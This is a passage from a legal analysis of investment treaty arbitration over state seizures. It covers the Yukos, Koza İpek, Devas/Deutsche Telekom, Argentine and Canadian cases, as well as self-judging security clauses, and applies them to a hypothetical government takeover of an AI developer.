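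The tribunals concluded that the state had wanted to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and had not held the auction to collect tax. In 2010 and 2012, two tribunals in Stockholm had already reached similar conclusions in claims by small shareholders, and found that the auction was rigged. Those shareholders won only about $3.5 million and $2 million. Swedish courts later decided that neither tribunal had jurisdiction, because the treaties allowed arbitration only over the amount of compensation.

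The government's complaint about Yukos was partly justified. Some of the trading companies had no real business in the regions where they claimed tax relief, and the arbitrators found that Yukos had abused the system. They calculated the shareholders' loss at $66.7 billion but awarded a quarter less because of this abuse. A pretext can be partly true, and a government that wants to seize a company will usually look for something the company really did wrong.

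Because Russia had paid no compensation, the finding of expropriation did not depend on its motive. Russia also argued that the treaty's exception for taxation covered its actions. The tribunals answered that the exception protects only genuine taxation, not a taking that the state merely calls a tax. A tribunal could reason the same way about a false claim of national security, although the wording of some security exceptions would make this harder.

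IISD's *Yukos v. Russia* describes the three awards for indirect expropriation as the largest known in investment treaty arbitration. The arbitrators valued the company at the date of the award because this produced a higher sum. They gave Russia 180 days to pay before interest began to compound annually. They also ordered Russia to repay about $60 million of the claimants' legal fees, about three quarters of the total. The claimants therefore spent around $80 million, more than twelve times the average Allen & Overy found for investors.

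### The same allegation before the European Court of Human Rights

Yukos itself had complained in 2004 to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The European Convention on Human Rights protects companies' property as well as people's. Its Article 18 forbids states to restrict rights for purposes the convention doesn't allow, so an Article 18 complaint is close to an allegation of pretext.

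In its main judgment, in September 2011, the court found several violations. Yukos had been given too little time to prepare its defence in the first tax case, some of the penalties were retroactive, and the bailiffs had enforced the debts too quickly and inflexibly. But the judges accepted that the trading companies were shams and that Russia was entitled to tax the income. They rejected the Article 18 complaint because, apart from these violations, they saw no defects from which they could conclude that Russia had misused the proceedings to destroy Yukos and take its assets. In July 2014, two weeks after the arbitral awards, the court ordered Russia to pay the shareholders €1.87 billion, about a twentieth of what the arbitrators had granted.

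Both bodies had looked at the same tax demands and the same auction, but they reached different conclusions partly because the arbitrators had more evidence. The arbitrators had more than 8,800 exhibits and heard witnesses under cross-examination, whereas the Strasbourg court works mainly from written submissions. The standard of proof also differed. Strasbourg judges at that time started from a strong presumption that governments act in good faith, and in Khodorkovsky's own case, decided a few months earlier, they had demanded incontrovertible proof of an improper motive, which hardly any government leaves.

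The court has since relaxed this standard. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017) it accepted that circumstantial evidence can prove an ulterior purpose, and that where a government had both a proper and an improper purpose, the judges should decide which one predominated. The Yukos complaint might have a better chance under this test, but it could still fail because the judges had accepted that much of the tax was due.

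### How Turkey took over Koza İpek

Koza İpek consisted of 18 companies in 11 sectors. It owned newspapers, radio stations, television channels and the gold-mining company Koza Altın, about 30 per cent of which traded on the Istanbul stock exchange. Its chairman, Akın İpek, acknowledged links with Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish preacher living in the United States. Gülen's followers had been allies of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government until late 2013, when a corruption investigation reached its ministers. Koza's media reported on the investigation.

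*Ipek Investment Limited v. Republic of Türkiye* (2022), an ICSID arbitral award, describes in detail what followed. İpek said that people close to the government sent him lists of journalists to dismiss. On 31 December 2013 the authorities halted work at one of the group's five main gold mines. In May 2015 MASAK, the Turkish financial crimes board, wrote to Koza Altın to say that the company was under investigation, and on 1 September police searched the group's offices.

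On 26 October 2015 an Ankara court appointed 25 trustees to replace the directors of 22 Koza companies. It relied on a police report that linked the group to Gülen's movement, which Turkey classes as a terrorist organisation. The trustees reopened the group's television channels and newspapers under their own editorial control, then closed them in February 2016 after the audience collapsed.

The trustees were supposed to be temporary. On 1 July 2016 a change in the law let them exercise shareholders' rights too. After the failed coup of 15 July 2016, Turkey declared a state of emergency, notified the Council of Europe that it was suspending some rights, and began to legislate by decree. In September a state fund that normally deals with failed banks took over from the trustees. A decree of January 2017 allowed a minister to sell or liquidate the companies, and another a month later voided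 any share transfers made since the investigation began. In 2024 Turkey's sovereign wealth fund took over the gold mines. The state therefore gained control years before it gained ownership, and each step depended on the one before it.

Some of the evidence for a pretext is strong. MASAK found no money laundering in its reports up to June 2016. It did not conclude that Koza had financed terrorism until the emergency decrees had listed Koza entities as affiliates of a terrorist group. In November 2018 a London magistrates' court refused to extradite İpek, treating the Turkish case against him as politically motivated.

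### Why the British holding company lost

As Turkish citizens, the İpek family could not bring a treaty claim against Turkey. On 26 May 2015, eight days after Koza Altın received the letter from MASAK, they set up Ipek Investment Limited in England. According to the family, they signed a contract on 7 June to exchange their shares in the Turkish parent company for shares in the British one, and completed the exchange on 31 August by endorsing the share certificates. In May 2018 the British company claimed about $6 billion under the investment treaty between Britain and Turkey.

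Turkey replied that the family had invented the contract and backdated it. Ten days before the supposed signing, the only transaction in the lawyers' files concerned 10 per cent of the shares. The British company had told the authorities that it was dormant throughout 2015. The family dated the completion one day before the police search, a coincidence that Turkey said "beggars belief". The arbitrators assumed that the documents were genuine, without deciding the point, and asked whether the claim could still succeed.

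The tribunal first had to decide when the British company acquired an investment in Turkey. The contract of 7 June gave it only a promise of shares at a later date, which it could not sell or transfer without the other parties' consent. The company therefore owned nothing in Turkey until 31 August at the earliest. The search warrant that the claim listed as Turkey's first breach was dated the same day.

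The tribunal then asked whether a reasonable person in İpek's position could have foreseen on that date that Turkey might expropriate all or part of the business. It accepted that the group had come under increasing pressure in 2014 and that transferring £60 million to a new London subsidiary was a sensible precaution. It found that neither this pressure, nor the state's takeover of the Gülen-linked Bank Asya in February 2015, nor the letter from MASAK was enough on its own to make an expropriation foreseeable. By the end of August, however, it had become foreseeable, and the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of process. The family might have done better if the arbitrators had accepted 7 June as the relevant date.

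Under this reasoning, an owner's evidence that a seizure was political can also help the state. To prove a pretext, İpek had to show that the government had been hostile to him for years, and his own witnesses did so convincingly. One of them, a former head of Koza's media companies, said that relations had deteriorated irreparably after October 2013. But the same evidence helped Turkey, because an owner who has known for years that the government is hostile to him can hardly be surprised when it acts. The tribunal did not say that Turkey had behaved lawfully, and it expressly left the allegations on both sides undecided.

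A year earlier, the ICSID tribunal in *Cascade Investments NV v. Republic of Turkey* (2021) had dismissed a similar claim. Cascade, a Belgian company, had acquired 99.94 per cent of a Turkish newspaper distributor, according to UNCTAD. The published award leaves out most of the facts. Cascade argued that the rule against abuse applies only when owners reorganise their own group, and that it was a separate buyer. The arbitrators accepted that a normal sale at a fair price would rarely raise suspicion, but held that they could examine the reasons for an unusual one. They found that the purchase was part of a scheme to put a domestic business under foreign ownership when state action was already foreseeable.

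The arbitrators called the scheme understandable from the point of view of people trying to save the business, but they ordered Cascade to pay all the arbitration costs and half of Turkey's legal fees. According to IAReporter's *Cascade v. Turkey tribunal expresses concern about the state’s treatment*, they also voiced concern about how the state had treated opposition media. A tribunal can therefore sympathize with an investor and still conclude that it has no power to help.

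### When owners may move their shares to a treaty country

Tribunals do not object to owners choosing a holding company for the treaty protection it brings. The tribunal in *Tidewater v. Venezuela* called it "a perfectly legitimate goal" to seek protection from the general risk of future disputes. The leading case on the limit to this practice is the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Philip Morris Asia Limited v. The Commonwealth of Australia* (2015). Australia's government announced in April 2010 that it would require plain cigarette packaging. According to the law firm Dorsey (2016), Philip Morris moved its Australian subsidiaries under its Hong Kong company in February 2011. The Hong Kong company filed its claim on the day parliament passed the law.

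Philip Morris said it had only wanted to simplify the group's structure. The tribunal found that treaty protection was the main purpose, if not the only one, and that the claim was therefore an abuse. Under its test, a dispute is foreseeable when there is a "reasonable prospect" that a measure which could lead to a treaty claim will materialise. The *Cascade* tribunal adopted this test and clarified that a dispute can be foreseeable even if the claimant did not see the danger, as long as a reasonable investor would have. It also clarified that the danger must be real but need not be highly probable, and that the investor need not have predicted the exact measure, because a government can choose among many.

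| Case | When the shares moved | The dispute at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yukos v. Russia* | By about 2001 | None; the arrests began in 2003 | Claim allowed |
| *Mobil v. Venezuela* | 2005–2006 | Taxes and royalties already in dispute; nationalisation came in 2007 | Allowed for the nationalisation only |
| *Tidewater v. Venezuela* | Early 2009 | A quarrel over unpaid bills; seizure came in May 2009 | Allowed for the seizure |
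| *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia* | February 2011 | Government had announced the measure | Abuse |
| *Ipek v. Türkiye* | August 2015 at the earliest | Investigation open; search warrant issued that day | Abuse |

In Yukos, Russian citizens stood behind the claimants much as Turkish citizens stood behind Ipek Investment in Koza İpek. Russia objected that the companies were shells and that the dispute was really between Russians and their own state. The tribunals replied that the treaty required only incorporation in another member country. The owners had set up their structure before the arrests, for tax and other business reasons, so nobody could plausibly call it a response to them. *Tidewater* suggests that setting up a structure even a few months before a seizure can be enough if the state has given no sign of what is coming, although few owners would want to rely on that.

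Some treaties close this route with a denial-of-benefits clause, which lets a state refuse protection to a company that is owned by outsiders and has no substantial business in its supposed home state. Russia invoked such a clause in the Energy Charter Treaty. The Yukos tribunals held that a state must actually exercise the right and that a refusal applies only to the future, so a state that waits until it receives a claim is too late. Other tribunals have let states deny benefits later. In *Pac Rim v. El Salvador*, the claimant was a mining company, an American shell with a Canadian parent. It survived the objection that it had abused the process, but lost its treaty claim because the tribunal let El Salvador deny benefits after the arbitration had begun.

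A treaty's wording also determines whose ownership counts. The 2008 treaty between the United States and Rwanda lets a state deny benefits to a shell company that its own nationals own or control. An American founder who held shares in an AI developer through a Rwandan shell would therefore gain no treaty protection if the US government invoked the clause. A foreign investor with real offices and staff in its home state would be much less likely to lose protection this way.

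### What evidence of pretext persuades a tribunal

The Yukos awards are the best guide, because the tribunals examined the state's reason in depth and rejected it. No single fact was decisive, but the most persuasive evidence was that Russia's conduct did not fit its stated aim of collecting tax. It accepted $9.4 billion at auction from an unknown bidder, though a creditor would want a high price, and it blocked Yukos's means of paying the debt. A state company ended up with the assets. Evidence of Khodorkovsky's political activity suggested a motive, but it would have proved little without the irregularities in the tax case and the auction.

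Public criticism of the government carried less weight than documents. The Strasbourg court gave little value to political statements and reports about the Yukos affair. The *Ipek* tribunal was similarly cautious about Turkey's evidence. It excluded messages that İpek had allegedly sent on an encrypted service, because Turkey would not supply the source data or call the people who had compiled the messages. A claimant can benefit when the state is reluctant to show its files, but only if the case reaches a decision on the merits.

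Most of the Turkish cases either did not get that far or went against the investor. Daily Jus (2023) lists three more ICSID claims involving the coup attempt, including Cascade's. In another of the three, according to UNCTAD, a Kuwaiti shareholder in a clothing company passed the jurisdictional stage but lost on the merits in October 2023. So no tribunal in these decided cases has found Turkey's security reasons false, though none has endorsed the seizure of Koza İpek either.

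If a government seized an AI developer, a tribunal could compare the stated danger with what the government did after taking over. If officials said that a model was too dangerous to release and then sold access to it, or handed the company to a friendly competitor at a low price, the contradiction would resemble the Yukos auction. Evidence that the government had refused serious offers to improve security would also help an investor. A careful government could avoid most of this by keeping the model locked away, appointing independent managers and recording its reasons, and its real motive might then be impossible to prove. Proof would also be harder than in Yukos, where the tax bills and auction were public, because much of the evidence about a dangerous model would be secret.

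### Collecting from a state that refuses to pay

Russia did not pay the Yukos awards and challenged them in the Dutch courts, which had jurisdiction because the arbitration had its legal seat in The Hague. In 2016 the district court set the awards aside, holding that Russia had never validly agreed to arbitrate because it had not ratified the treaty and the arbitration clause conflicted with Russian law. An appeal court restored the awards in 2020, so for almost four years the shareholders could not easily enforce them.

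In November 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected most of Russia's remaining arguments but sent one back to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, that argument was that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. The Amsterdam court dismissed it in February 2024, and the Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025, more than eleven years after the awards and twenty after the first claims. The court called this "a definitive end" to the dispute over the awards (AP, 2025).

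Russia now owes more than $65 billion including interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025). The debt has grown by only about 2.5 per cent a year since 2014, much less than Russia pays to borrow. Delay has therefore cost Russia little, even if it eventually pays.

As far as is publicly known, the shareholders have not recovered any substantial part of the money. Their first attempts to collect it met both legal and political resistance. In 2015 bailiffs in Belgium and France froze Russian state accounts and property, and Russia threatened to retaliate against foreign property in Moscow. Belgium changed its law that summer to make foreign states' assets harder to seize, and France did something similar in 2016. An investor's ability to enforce an award depends partly on governments that want to protect their own relations with the debtor state.

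The shareholders are now trying to enforce the awards in several countries. In March 2026 the High Court in London confirmed that they may enforce them, according to *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа* (2026) in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ. Russia is appealing. According to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*, the Court of Appeal ordered it to lodge nearly £1 million as security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost. In Washington a federal judge has considered pausing the American case until a higher court decides another case that raises the same issue.

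The largest target is in Belgium, where the securities depository Euroclear holds roughly €190 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of what the European Union immobilised after the invasion of Ukraine. Two of the Yukos shareholders are asking Belgian courts for access to Russian assets there, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026). Central bank reserves normally have strong immunity, and European governments plan to use the money mainly to support Ukraine. In October 2026 an EU court refused to let the two shareholders join the Russian central bank's own lawsuit over the frozen assets, as Life.ru's *Суд ЕС не пустил экс-акционеров ЮКОСа в процесс по иску ЦБ* (2026) reported.

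Other creditors are competing for Russia's remaining assets abroad. In Finland, bailiffs are handling claims of more than €25 billion against Russia and the gas company Gazprom, according to Коммерсантъ's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026). One is a separate claim of €4.3 billion by Yukos Capital, a Luxembourg company, under a 2021 award. The Ukrainian gas company Naftogaz is pursuing €4.9 billion, and in 2024 it had Russian property worth more than €35 million seized, less than one per cent of its claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle expects that the creditors will probably not get most of their money, because Finland has too few Russian assets that bailiffs can sell.

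Small awards are easier to collect. Franz Sedelmayer, whose St Petersburg venture lost its building by presidential decree, won about $2.35 million in 1998. He spent more than a decade pursuing the money and got it by forcing the sale of Russian state property in Germany and Sweden. Selling a single apartment block can cover an award of that size, but no collection of buildings abroad would come close to the $65 billion owed in the Yukos case. A larger award therefore does not deter a state proportionally more, at least when the state is prepared to resist.

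Russia has not paid the €1.87 billion that the Strasbourg court awarded either. Its Constitutional Court ruled in January 2017 that payment would violate the Russian constitution. The Yukos affair did not drive away foreign investors, and some bought into Rosneft, the company that had gained most from it. BP bought shares in Rosneft's 2006 flotation, while Yukos was being liquidated, and in 2013 it came to own almost a fifth of the company. A state with more commercial property abroad than Russia, and a greater need to borrow there, would find it much harder to ignore an award for twelve years.

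## Devas and Deutsche Telekom against India: one security decision, two tribunals

The Yukos arbitrators did not have to decide how far they could question a claim of national security, because Russia called its seizure of the company tax collection. India made such a claim in February 2011, when its cabinet cancelled a satellite contract held by Devas Multimedia, a young Indian company with American and German backers. Two groups of shareholders challenged the decision before separate tribunals. In 2016 one tribunal attributed 60 per cent of the decision to security and cut the investors' compensation accordingly. In 2017 the other rejected the security defence altogether.

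### The contract and its cancellation

Devas wanted to send video and broadband to mobile users across India by satellite, with help from transmitters on the ground. In January 2005 it signed a lease with Antrix, the state-owned commercial arm of the Indian space agency. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) in The Hague later administered both treaty cases, and its *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* (2016) sets out the terms of the lease. Devas would get 90 per cent of the capacity of two new satellites, including 70 megahertz (MHz) of the S-band, a range of radio frequencies that small moving receivers can pick up. It would pay $20 million up front for each satellite and an annual fee starting at $9 million.

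The armed forces wanted S-band spectrum too. A planning paper of October 2005 put their needs at 86 MHz by 2010 and 208 MHz by 2020. In December 2009 they asked the space agency for 17.5 MHz for the period up to 2012, another 40 MHz by 2017 and another 50 MHz by 2022. Nobody told Devas that these requests might threaten its contract.

The government moved quickly only after the *Hindu Business Line* suggested, on 31 May and 1 June 2010, that Devas had quietly obtained valuable spectrum. India was already dealing with the "2G scandal" over the corrupt sale of mobile spectrum. On 16 June K. Radhakrishnan, who then ran the space department, the space agency and Antrix, asked government lawyers whether they could annul the contract. The Space Commission, which he also chaired, decided on 2 July to annul it. The additional solicitor general then advised leaving the final decision to the cabinet,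 because the contract excused Antrix from performing if a sovereign act of the government prevented it.

For the next seven months officials kept assuring the investors that the project was on track. On 17 February 2011 the Cabinet Committee on Security, chaired by the prime minister, annulled the contract. Its statement cited the needs of defence and paramilitary forces, but also "other public utility services", "societal needs" and "strategic requirements". An Indian official later testified that societal needs included remote teaching, crop forecasting and rural communications.

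### Why one decision led to several cases

Devas was an Indian company and had no treaty claim against India, so it sued Antrix under the contract. In 2015 a tribunal of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) awarded it $672 million plus interest, according to the investors' statement on PR Newswire, *Hague Tribunal Unanimously Finds Indian Government Liable for Expropriating Investments*.

The foreign shareholders could sue India itself. IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* explains that three of them were Mauritian companies and relied on India's treaty with Mauritius. One, CC/Devas, was an affiliate of Columbia Capital, a venture capital firm in Virginia. The United States has no investment treaty with India, so American money invested through the Mauritian company gained treaty protection it would otherwise have lacked. Deutsche Telekom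 owned 19.65 per cent of Devas through a subsidiary in Singapore and sued under India's treaty with Germany. India objected that this treaty did not cover indirect holdings, but the tribunal disagreed.

No rule required either tribunal to follow the other. The Deutsche Telekom arbitrators received the CC/Devas award, asked both sides to comment on it, and then reached their own conclusion. A state that seizes a company with investors from several countries may therefore have to defend the same decision several times, and a win against one shareholder does not protect it from claims by the others.

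### Two clauses and two tests

| | *CC/Devas v. India* (2016) | *Deutsche Telekom v. India* (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests" | Restrictions "to the extent necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" |
| What India had to prove | A link between the decision and an essential security interest | That the decision was necessary for such an interest |
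| What the investors had to prove | Something serious, such as bad faith, to overturn a security decision | Nothing beyond rebutting India's case |
| Where the tribunal looked | Mainly the cabinet committee's own statement | The statement, the files behind it and the events of the next four years |
| Security defence | Accepted for 60 per cent | Rejected |
| Breaches found | Expropriation of the other 40 per cent; unfair treatment before the decision | Unfair treatment |
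| Compensation before interest | About $111 million | About $93 million |

Neither clause made the state the sole judge of its own security, as clauses in some treaties do, and India did not argue otherwise. *Investment Arbitrators Weigh In on GATT Article XXI* (2018) quotes the CC/Devas tribunal as saying that only specific wording could have that effect. The tribunal still gave India "a wide measure of deference" because security concerns the "existential core" of a state. Under the Mauritian treaty, India had to show that the decision to cancel served an *essential* security interest, but not that cancellation was necessary or the only solution.

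The majority accepted that reserving spectrum for the armed and paramilitary forces met this requirement, but it could not see how tracking trains did. It also refused to treat "strategic" as another word for military, because governments also have economic, health and energy strategies. India could take spectrum for such purposes, but it had to pay compensation.

The Deutsche Telekom tribunal set a stricter test in the PCA's *Interim Award* (2017). India's decision had to be "principally targeted" at essential security and objectively required to protect it, and the tribunal would consider whether India had reasonable alternatives. It too promised some deference, and it did not ask India to prove that it had no other option. But it reasoned that the clause must protect something more important than an ordinary public interest, because a successful defence removes even the duty to pay for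 a lawful taking.

The CC/Devas tribunal agreed that when the security clause applies, the state owes nothing, even if the taking is permanent, but held that the clause does not erase earlier breaches. All three arbitrators held India liable for unfair treatment between the Space Commission's resolution and the cabinet committee's decision, because honest officials would have told the investors that the contract was in danger. India argued that security required silence, but both tribunals held that it could have given a general warning without revealing secrets.

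### The same files, read differently

Both tribunals noted that India had called none of the senior officials who prepared the decision as witnesses. Both had to rely mainly on documents, and they disagreed about what some of the most important documents proved.

One was a secret note from the cabinet secretary to the prime minister, written two months after the cancellation. It gave the reasons as "non-transparency and one-sided skew in risk sharing arrangements", meaning that the contract was opaque and favoured Devas. The CC/Devas majority dealt with the note in a footnote, because the cabinet committee had not given those reasons. The majority thought fear of a scandal probably explained the sudden rush in June 2010, but added that political considerations often influence public decisions and that this did not make the decision invalid. The Deutsche Telekom tribunal accepted the note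 as a reliable account of the main reasons.

The CC/Devas tribunal cited the figures from the record of the December 2009 meeting at which, India argued, the military's needs had "crystallized". The Deutsche Telekom tribunal studied an unredacted version and found that the officers had agreed to look for other ways of meeting the shortfall and to rely on a planned military satellite. Nothing in the record suggested that the military's needs were incompatible with Devas's contract.

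According to the 2017 PCA award, India licensed another part of the S-band to state-owned operators for commercial use in May 2010, months after the supposed shortage. After the contract was cancelled, ministries argued for almost four years about whether to keep Devas's share for satellites or auction it. The arbitrators concluded that the cancellation could not have been necessary for security when the government had not settled on a use for the spectrum.

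That inference is not conclusive, because a government may sensibly reserve a scarce resource first and divide it later, and the military's requests were real and older than the scandal. But India had to prove necessity, and it produced no evidence that anyone had considered a less drastic step, such as taking back part of the spectrum or accepting Devas's offer to serve the armed forces. On the evidence, the Deutsche Telekom decision is more convincing than the Devas decision.

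The treaties' different wording only partly explains the different outcomes. David Haigh, who dissented in CC/Devas, would have rejected the defence even under the looser phrase "directed to", and the Deutsche Telekom tribunal quoted him with approval.

### The 60/40 split in money

The CC/Devas majority never showed how it arrived at 60 per cent. It observed that governments seldom grant the military everything it asks for and that India already kept a tenth of the satellites' capacity for itself. The 17.5 MHz that the forces wanted immediately was a quarter of Devas's 70 MHz. Their requests up to 2017 came to 57.5 MHz, or 82 per cent, and those up to 2022 exceeded the full 70 MHz. The majority could have defended almost any share in this range.

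Security's 60 per cent share came to 42 MHz, and the other 28 MHz was for other public purposes. The tribunal then applied the same percentages to the value of the investment. In October 2020 it set compensation at about $111 million plus interest. If that sum is 40 per cent of the total, the investment was worth about $278 million, and India avoided paying about $167 million because of the security clause.

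Deutsche Telekom's tribunal awarded it about $93 million plus interest in May 2020, with no such deduction. A 60/40 split would have left the company with about $37 million. The awards are not directly comparable, because the investors held different stakes and each tribunal valued the business separately.

Reducing a company's value in proportion to its spectrum is also crude. With only 28 MHz, Devas might have run a smaller service worth more than 40 per cent of the original, or it might not have had a viable business at all.

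### Fraud rulings, seized assets and the US Supreme Court

After the 2016 award, the Indian space department promised to take legal action and to pursue its "sovereign strategic security interests", according to Millennium Post's *Devas-Antrix deal*. The Dutch and Swiss courts, which had jurisdiction over the two arbitrations, rejected India's challenges to the rulings on liability.

India also accused Devas of fraud. Its federal investigators issued a charge sheet on 11 August 2016, 17 days after the CC/Devas award, though they had opened the case the year before. India then unsuccessfully asked both tribunals to suspend their proceedings. In January 2021 the government authorised Antrix to seek the liquidation of Devas, and a company tribunal ordered it that May. The Supreme Court of India upheld the order in January 2022. It accepted that Devas had won the contract by fraud, with the help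 of officials, and had offered technology it did not have. In August 2022 the Delhi High Court set aside the ICC award for the same reason.

The timing of India's fraud allegations is suspicious, because India did not mention fraud when it cancelled the contract. But officials had complained of irregularities as early as 2010, and the investors' success in arbitration does not prove that the contract was free of fraud. Foreign courts have given the Indian findings little weight. In March 2023 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court refused to reopen the Deutsche Telekom award, and that December Singapore's Court of Appeal held that India could not reargue objections it had already lost in Switzerland. The Mauritian shareholders have started a second treaty claim over the liquidation.

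The investors have had mixed results in trying to collect. In late 2021 the Mauritian shareholders persuaded a court in Quebec to freeze money that the airlines' association IATA held for Air India and India's airports authority. In January 2022 the court released the airports authority's money and halved the freeze on Air India's. Devas's shareholders also secured a claim on an Indian government flat in Paris worth about €3.8 million. In April 2025 the High Court in London held that India had not given up its immunity merely by joining the New York Convention.

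A federal court in Washington state confirmed the ICC award in 2020, with a judgment of about $1.3 billion against Antrix. An appeals court reversed this because Antrix had too few connections with the United States. On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the US statute on state immunity does not require such connections, only that an exception to immunity applies and that the creditor has properly served its papers. The justices sent the case back so that the appeals court could consider Antrix's other objections, including a constitutional one.

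The decision makes it easier to bring foreign states and their companies before American courts, though not necessarily to collect from them. Deutsche Telekom's American case was still before the appeals court in Washington, D.C., in October 2025, when the court issued an order recorded in italaw's *Deutsche Telekom AG v. Republic of India* (2025). As far as is publicly known, India had by then paid neither treaty award, more than 14 years after it cancelled the contract.

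### One clause and three results in Argentina

Both tribunals in the Indian cases drew on earlier claims by American investors against Argentina. The treaty between the United States and Argentina exempts "measures necessary for" public order and a state's "own essential security interests". At the turn of 2002, Argentina defaulted on its debt and abandoned the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar. It also converted gas companies' dollar-based tariffs into pesos, which drastically reduced their foreign shareholders' income. Argentina argued that the exemption covered these measures.

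In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) the arbitrators rejected this defence. They read the clause as if it contained the conditions of the necessity defence in customary law, found that Argentina had other options and had contributed to its own crisis, and ordered it to pay $133 million. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) another tribunal considered much the same measures. It excused the state for the 17 months from December 2001 to April 2003, held it liable for the rest, and awarded the investors about $57 million. One arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat in both cases.

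*Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2008) went further in the state's favour. The tribunal asked whether Argentina had reasonable alternatives that would have worked as well, and accepted the defence for nearly all the disputed measures. The investor, an American insurer, had claimed more than $110 million. The tribunal awarded it $2.8 million over an offer Argentina made to holders of its treasury bills in 2004, after the worst of the crisis.

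A committee reviewing the CMS award in 2007 concluded that the tribunal had wrongly merged the treaty clause with the customary defence. The committee could not annul an award for an error of law, so Argentina still had to pay. In 2010 another committee annulled the award in *Sempra v. Argentina* because the arbitrators had not applied the clause. The tribunals in both Indian cases treated the two defences separately, which helps states because the treaty clause is easier to satisfy.

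The disagreement also affected who judged India. In 2013 India challenged two of the CC/Devas arbitrators, Marc Lalonde and Francisco Orrego Vicuña, arguing that they had committed themselves to a view of security clauses in the Argentine cases. The official deciding the challenge removed only Orrego Vicuña. His replacement, Haigh, voted against India, while Lalonde joined the majority that accepted part of India's defence.

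Nobody seriously doubted that Argentina's crisis was real, so these cases are little help in understanding pretexts. They do show two more ways to divide liability, by period in LG&E and by measure in Continental. The CC/Devas majority instead divided liability for a single decision according to the purposes behind it.

### Deference without an exception: Global Telecom v. Canada

A tribunal can also defer to a state's security judgement when it applies the ordinary standards of a treaty. Global Telecom, an Egyptian company, financed Wind Mobile, which entered the Canadian market after a spectrum auction in 2008. Canadian law stopped Global Telecom from holding voting control. When Canada relaxed the rule in 2012, the company applied to convert its shares, and the government opened a national security review. Global Telecom withdrew its application in 2013, later sold its stake, and brought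 a claim under the Canada-Egypt treaty.

In March 2020 the ICSID tribunal dismissed the claims, with one arbitrator dissenting. The majority was unwilling to second-guess Canada's view of its own security, and it did not find that officials had conducted the review arbitrarily or in bad faith.

The facts in Global Telecom's case against Canada favoured the state much more than those in the Indian cases. Canada used a standing legal procedure to examine a change of control that had not yet happened, whereas India ended a signed contract after months of concealment. Because Global Telecom withdrew, the tribunal also had no final refusal to assess. An investor who already controls a company and loses it to an emergency decree would have a stronger case.

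### Mixed motives in the seizure of an AI developer

If a government took over an AI developer and relied on a clause like India's, a tribunal could first decide which of the government's stated aims were essential security interests. Keeping a model that can attack power grids away from hostile states would almost certainly qualify, but protecting jobs or national leadership in a "strategic" technology probably would not. Under a clause that says "necessary", the arbitrators could also ask why a less drastic measure would not have been enough.

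A second motive would not automatically defeat the security defence. Under the CC/Devas approach, it reduces the state's protection, and only if it appears in the official decision. If the decision mentioned only security, a minister's private wish to punish the owner would make little difference unless the investor could prove bad faith. Under the Deutsche Telekom approach, the same wish could help defeat the defence entirely, because the arbitrators examine the files to decide what the measure was mainly for. A genuine security need that would have justified the takeover by itself should still succeed as a defence, even if some officials were also pleased to see the owner go.

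Apportioning the seizure of an AI developer by purpose would be harder than apportioning spectrum was in India. A tribunal can assign units of spectrum to different users, but a company has one management and its models serve many purposes at once. The methods from the Argentine cases fit better. A tribunal might excuse emergency control for some months and require compensation once the danger had passed. It might also accept the takeover but treat a later sale to a friendly competitor as a separate expropriation.

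The duty to warn investors would also be weaker in an AI seizure. India controlled the satellites, so it would have risked nothing by telling Devas that the contract was in danger. A warning to an AI developer could give its owner time to copy the model abroad, so a tribunal would probably accept silence. It would be less likely to excuse officials who reassured investors while preparing the takeover.

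The seizure of an AI developer would put much more money at stake than the Devas cases did. For a foreign fund with a $10 billion holding, a 60/40 split would remove $6 billion of compensation. A government would therefore have a strong reason to plead security even when security was only one of its aims, and to leave the others out of the written decision.

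## Seda and Riverside Coffee: clauses that let the state judge for itself

India had to show both tribunals that its decision served an essential security interest, because its treaties did not leave that judgement to the state. Many newer treaties contain a self-judging clause, which exempts measures that the state itself "considers necessary" for its security. A government that seized a company under one of these treaties would have a much stronger defence than India did.

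Two ICSID tribunals have applied such a clause in publicly known awards. In *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024), the clause defeated a claim by American property investors for more than $255 million. In *Riverside Coffee, LLC v. Republic of Nicaragua* (2025), it covered about two months of a three-year dispute over an American-owned plantation, and the investor lost on the remaining period for other reasons. Both tribunals accepted that the state decides what is necessary, but they also checked whether it had relied on the clause in good faith. The United States had argued in *Seda* that arbitrators had no power to do so.

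### From the Nicaragua judgment to the American model treaties

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials or the arms trade, or is taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". The friendship and commerce treaty that the United States signed with Nicaragua in 1956 left out "it considers" and exempted measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests.

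The omission mattered in 1986, when the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, ruled on Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The court compared the 1956 treaty with the GATT and concluded that, because the treaty lacked the words "it considers", the judges could decide for themselves whether the American measures had been necessary. It reasoned the same way in 1996 about a similar American treaty with Iran.

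The American government responded by changing its treaties, though not immediately. Its 1991 treaty with Argentina still had the older wording, so arbitrators could examine Argentina's crisis measures for themselves. The 1998 treaty with Mozambique had the new wording, as did the 2004 and 2012 model treaties, which American negotiators use as templates. Other countries copied the idea. According to *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* (2022), 148 investment agreements concluded since 2005 contain a self-judging clause. Most older treaties have no security exception. Wolters Kluwer's *Angel Samuel Seda and Others v Colombia* reports that only 408 of the 2,592 treaties UNCTAD has analysed contain one.

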